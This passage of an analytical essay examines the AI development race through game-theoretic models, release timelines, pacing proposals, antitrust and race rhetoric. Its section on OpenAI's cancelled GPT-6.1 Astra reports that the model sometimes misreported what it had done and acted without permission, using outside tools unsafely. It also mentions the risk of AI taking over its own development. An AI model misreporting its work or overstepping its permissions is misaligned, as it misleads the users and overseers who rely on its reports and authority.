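| 22 September | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
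| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 |

NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counted at least 10 to 12 models and variants from the major American developers in September, and cited the newspaper Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies. It concluded that nobody was slowing down. The totals are a poor measure of whether development slowed, because they come without figures for earlier months and count a minor variant the same as a major advance.

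Many of the American releases made existing abilities cheaper. Last Week in AI (2026) describes them as mid-tier and cost-reduced models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the same weeks. It cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 and matched Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.1 on most work. As a safeguard, it passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found no sign of a pause in early October, but its main Anthropic example was Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic said cost about 75% less to run than its predecessor.

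These releases are compatible with Amodei's proposal to slow the improvement of the best models. He had written that this would not mean halting training or technical progress. However, the releases show that the companies were still competing hard for customers, and cheaper models can give more people access to dangerous abilities even if they add no new ones.

The governments involved discouraged restraint. President Trump said that whoever won AI would win, and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that when Trump presented the White House accord on 29 September, he predicted that the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. Developers who expect no second place have more reason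 to race than those who expect to share the market.

The companies that signed the accord promised to make a board committee responsible for safety controls and to meet regularly to develop common standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce these promises in court.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model completed difficult tasks without help more often than earlier ones and wrote better, but it was worse in two respects. It was sometimes dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without permission, at times using outside tools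 when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness, since a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short of OpenAI's safety standard.

The timing made the decision commercially costly. OpenAI announced it one day before its annual conference for software developers, and it competes with Anthropic for those customers. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement. No binding agreement required OpenAI to cancel, and no rival had announced a comparable cancellation that it could copy.

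A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have released the model, so OpenAI's payoffs were evidently different. One likely reason is that much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI. Customers don't want an agent that misleads them or exceeds its authority, and another public incident would have been damaging for a company already under investigation by journalists and outside researchers. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The decision fits the coordination game, in which a lone risky release damages the company responsible. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

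CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI shelved the model after Amodei's call and Altman's endorsement. That call may have made the decision easier to explain to investors. But Jain's reasons concerned OpenAI's own tests, and they would have been just as good without Amodei's essay.

The cancellation is also close to the kind of event that could solve the reflection problem, because the fault lay in one company's model. If Anthropic's speed depended strongly on OpenAI's, Anthropic should have slowed down too. It released Haiku 5.5 nine days later, which suggests it didn't. The test is weak because Haiku 5.5 was small and probably almost finished, and a delay to a larger model might not have become public. Anthropic may also have looked for the same faults in its own models, in which case the event affected both companies directly.

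The restraint was fairly short-lived. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cited the cancelled model as evidence that the company was pacing its releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out the same month.

### Can companies copy caution?

One act of restraint did spread. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI began on 16 November with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had already started working with its evaluators by then. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so OpenAI's willingness to match this step is little evidence that it would match a slowdown.

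Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way caution can spread. When researchers join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, he writes, because they want to hire such people. If he is right, competition for staff gives developers an incentive to copy a rival's caution, and the race models leave this incentive out.

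Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so give its rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits. The rivals would then be drawing a mistaken inference from other people's behaviour, though here the mistake would usually do good. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front of the race to have this influence, and so encourages its rivals to build more powerful systems as well as safer ones. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

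In his November essay, Amodei relies less on setting an example and more on law. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced models. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and he doesn't make that promise depend on what rivals do.

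### What would a study of release timing need?

Any statistical test for copying must first estimate how often releases would coincide by chance. If five American developers released 11 models in September, the middle of NDTV's range, each developer's four rivals would together have released about nine that month. Even if every company chose its dates at random, 87% of releases would come within a week after a rival's, and an observer could mistake them for responses.

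A useful study would therefore need the release dates companies had planned before a rival's release, to see which ones changed. It would also need records of the safety tests each company had scheduled and completed, because an early release isn't necessarily riskier. Researchers could then estimate how much a rival's release raises the weekly chance that a developer with a nearly finished model will release it. They would also need to check the weeks before the rival's release, since a developer that expects it may try to release first.

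Events that affect only one company, such as a failed training run or a late delivery of chips, would help researchers distinguish copying from shared causes. They would still need internal messages or minutes to learn why companies copied. If directors discussed lost customers, competition would be the more likely explanation, whereas repeated references to how the company would look beside its rivals would point to reputation.

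Some of this evidence might come out in court. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They claimed, according to the Associated Press, that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American judges face a form of the reflection problem in such cases, because competitors often act alike without any agreement. Judges don't accept parallel behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, so plaintiffs usually need documents showing how the companies made their decisions.

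If the case gets far enough, the companies may have to hand over such documents. The threat of similar suits could also make executives more reluctant to discuss their plans with rivals or to write down their reasons. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

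## Where do these models fail?

Some objections apply to only one kind of model. Bubble models require a buyer, which a risky release doesn't have, and evolutionary models suit populations larger than a handful of companies. But models of rational developers and models of developers who imitate or miscalculate both depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, and both usually treat each company as a single decision-maker that sees the same danger as its rivals.

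### Which game is it?

Three recent models of a race between states have similar elements but lead to different conclusions about whether the states could stop racing. The same arguments apply to companies.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by

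(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20, so a cost of 15 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 25 makes it a coordination game. Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues don't say which game the United States and China are in.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, does take a side. It answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival's AI was running. In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Winning is worth *W*, and losing costs the same amount. The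 winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which costs both sides *D*. Building while the rival pauses is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, which makes the game a coordination game, when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of doom is enough to offset the expected gain from winning. Ash's 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

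At this threshold, a joint pause becomes possible but not necessarily likely. With the same payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). When *D* is nine times *W* and the risk is 10%, a side must be certain that its rival will pause. At a 15% risk it must be at least 63% sure, and at 20% at least 44% sure.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, go further and describe conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival races. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges for the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of winning:

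- below 1.6, both states race
- between 1.6 and 8.9, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria
- above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does

If one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time when both choose the same policy, and the cost is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

However, a state that "pauses" in this model can still win. If it pauses while an equally capable rival races, it reaches superintelligence first 18% of the time, and always safely, so "pausing" here describes careful development better than a moratorium. If a paused state could never win, pausing against a racing rival would leave it exposed to the same 15% risk with no chance of the prize. Racing would then always be the better response, and the range above 8.9 would disappear.

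All three models depend on how much danger a second racer adds. Abraham and colleagues assume that it adds none, as does the LessWrong post, so in both models racing is always the best response to racing. In the RAND example, a country would do better to hold back even against an accelerating rival if a second acceleration added more than 20 to the shared cost. Similarly, the LessWrong post's author tells a reader that pausing could be the only equilibrium at high levels of risk if the loser's AI could also escape control.

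The models also differ on the effect of repeated play. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation if the benefits of joint caution are large enough in the years before AGI. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, although accumulating risks of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

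Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control, and cite surveys, open letters and measures such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. Investment is unreliable evidence even of this, because in the model's middle range, states that would prefer a joint pause may race too.

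Modellers can reply that conditional results are still useful, since two people who disagree about a pause can use them to find which payoff they disagree about. Modellers of imitation need the same defence, because they have to know the payoffs to work out which developer looks successful, even though an imitator doesn't.

### A race without a finish line

Other critics reject the idea of a prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line and that leaders can't keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. In the RAND example, if such leaks raised the follower's payoff from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall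 from 20 to 10. A shared cost of 15 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. A self-improving AI might also preserve its maker's lead, they concede, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. This expectation has become harder to defend since May, because Amodei cited AI's growing contribution to its own development as a reason for the slowdown he proposed in September.

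Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, so a company that races hard may be mistaken in wanting to arrive first.

The best reply is that developers can compete without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers earn more when they are ahead, and even a lead of a few months can win customers. The criticism is more damaging to winner-take-all models, including Tan's model and Han and colleagues' races for a near-term prize.

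### Same evidence, different estimates

Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries have the same information and therefore see the same benefits and risks. Economists often relax this assumption by giving players different information, but they usually keep a common prior, meaning that everyone would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. John Harsanyi defended this approach in the 1960s. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people have a common prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. So under a common prior, lasting, open disagreement about AI risk would mean that somebody was reasoning badly.

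Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so reasonable people can start from different estimates of how likely one is. Suppose developers A and B would each gain 100 by releasing a safe model, lose 900 by releasing a dangerous one and get 0 by waiting. Each should release if it thinks the chance of danger is below 10%. An outside laboratory then publishes the results of two tests of the technology they share. The technology is twice as likely to pass each test if it is safe as if it is dangerous.

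| | A's estimate of the danger | B's estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 5% | 20% |
| After one pass | 2.6% | 11% |
| After two passes | 1.3% | 6% |

Developer A releases immediately, estimating an expected gain of 50. Developer B estimates an expected loss of 100 from the same release, so A looks reckless to B. B releases after the second pass and would have done so on the same day if A had never existed, though to an outsider it seems to have followed A. Both developers updated correctly on the same evidence.

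Real estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have criticised this way of describing the risk and said only that it is not zero.

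One optimist can determine the outcome for everyone. In the RAND example, suppose one country believes the shared cost is 15 and the other believes it is 25. The optimist accelerates whatever its rival does. The pessimist would rather both held back, but it accelerates because it knows the optimist will. Accelerating is its best response to the optimist's belief, and evidence that the optimist sincerely holds that belief makes the pessimist more certain to accelerate.

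Developers are also less likely to imitate each other when their priors differ. If B thinks A has been lucky so far, A's visible success gives B little reason to copy A. Models based on the Fermi rule leave out B's judgement about whether A was lucky.

Economists have good reason to keep the common prior, because without it a modeller can explain any choice by inventing a belief that justifies it. Researchers could avoid this by recording developers' estimates before a rival's release and checking whether those estimates predict what each developer does. They would have reason to distrust an estimate that falls just as a release becomes profitable.

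### A company is not one mind

In the models, a developer has one set of payoffs. A real company has founders, investors and staff, and their combined choices can be inconsistent even if each group's preferences are sensible. Suppose a board gives three groups one vote each on a new model:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | full release | hold back | limited release |
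| Investors | limited release | full release | hold back |
| Safety staff | hold back | limited release | full release |

The founders want a full release so that they can lead the market, but they would rather hold the model back than reveal it to rivals through a limited release that earns little. The investors prefer a limited release, which brings in revenue with limited liability, and they would take a full release over no revenue. The safety staff want as little exposure as possible, so they prefer holding back, then a limited release. If each group has one vote, a majority prefers a full release to holding back, holding back to a limited release, and a limited release to a full one, so the company has no consistent ranking of the three options. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

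The company's policy now depends on which options the board compares. In March it compares holding back with a limited release, and holds back. In April a rival launches, so the board compares holding back with a full release, and chooses the full release. The company seems to have copied its rival, although nobody's preferences have changed and two of the three groups would have preferred a limited release to the full one. No single set of payoffs can represent these choices.

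Control of a company can also change suddenly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days with a largely new board.

Individual leaders may also have private stakes. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether some of them die of old age or live almost indefinitely. Roussel and colleagues raise the same problem for states, where a party facing an election every four years may choose a policy that harms the country in the long run.

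Modellers can treat whoever has the final say in a company as the player. This works well for a company under one person's control, such as Musk's xAI. In other companies, intense competition may push investors, founders and staff towards the same policy, since they all lose if the company fails. But a model that assumes they agree can't explain decisions on which they remain divided.

### What would prove a model wrong?

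A coordination game can explain opposite histories, because it has one equilibrium in which all developers release and another in which they all hold back. Repeated games can explain even more. Abraham and colleagues use the Folk Theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who abandons it. The theorem also allows many less cooperative patterns. If two developers repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, testing together in nine months out of ten could be an equilibrium, and so could testing together in only one.

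Behavioural models have a similar problem when researchers can choose the parameters after seeing the results. Suppose 80% of developers copy a rival that earns 50 points more than they do. The Fermi rule fits this perfectly if the selection strength β is 0.028, but other values of β would have fitted 60% or 95% equally well. The rule makes a testable prediction only when researchers keep the same β for a new case. With β still at 0.028, for example, 67% of developers should copy a rival that is 25 points ahead. If 80% copied it instead, developers would seem to care about who was ahead but not by how much.

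Each model does rule something out, provided its payoffs and parameters are fixed in advance:

| Model | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A developer that expects no penalty or retaliation holds back while its rivals release |
| Coordination game | A developer with solid proof that every rival is holding back releases anyway |
| Restraint under threat of retaliation | Rivals see a developer break the agreement and don't respond |
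| Information cascade | Developers learn that all earlier releases relied on one test, but still follow them against their own results |
| Reputational herding | Executives copy rivals just as often in decisions that outsiders will never see |
| Copying the most successful | Developers copy failures as often as successes |
| Fixed rule of thumb | Developers drop the rule as soon as it stops being worthwhile, before anyone suffers a visible loss |

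A modeller could still explain away a failed prediction by revising the payoffs afterwards. For example, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a supporter of the prisoner's dilemma could have said that fear of scandal had temporarily changed the payoffs. Researchers also have to distinguish developers copying each other from developers responding to the same causes before they can apply most of these tests.

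Some models aren't meant to predict behaviour. *The Selfish Moratorium* says that its model doesn't forecast a pause, and shows only that a pause need not conflict with a state's self-interest. One consistent example is enough to prove that. Such a model can refute the claim that racing is inevitable, but it can't show why a particular developer released early.

### The people outside the game

Most of the models include only the players' gains and losses. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 15, a country that accelerates alone gains 5 and its rival loses 35. If ten other countries each bear that cost, they lose 150 in total, which the payoff table leaves out.

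Modellers can reply that outsiders matter to a developer only when they affect its payoffs, and that a model can include fines, lawsuits or lost customers as a penalty. This is reasonable if the penalty stays fixed, but governments decide how strictly to regulate partly based on what developers tell them about the race. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a penalty deters release only if it is more than one point. If developers persuaded the government to cut an expected penalty from 1.5 points to 0.5, releasing would be the better choice again.

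### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of an AI race and of describing AI development as one. The possible results they listed include cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict.

Later writers have documented how companies and politicians use the idea of an AI arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his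 main stated objection was that it focused on the largest models rather than the riskiest uses, so the veto doesn't show that the warning worked.

The warnings may also be wrong about the rival. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy, although the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and advises the United States not to provoke it.

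Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling, because each side would treat the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They add that such talk gives developers an excuse to neglect safety. Talk of a race could fulfil itself this way in the coordination game, where a developer should test only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. A developer that is 75% sure should test, but if speeches about an unstoppable race lower its confidence to 60%, it should release, which gives its rival real evidence of a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would not change what developers do unless they also weakened regulation.

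Laboratory experiments support the idea that labels affect trust. In a 2004 study by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two-thirds of players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it vanished when players moved one after the other. They concluded that the label had changed players' expectations of each other rather than their preferences.

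Supporters of race talk can answer that ignoring a real race is also dangerous. In the coordination game, a developer loses a full point if it wrongly trusts a rival. If it wrongly expects a race, it loses half a point at first, but a full point if the rival responds by releasing too.
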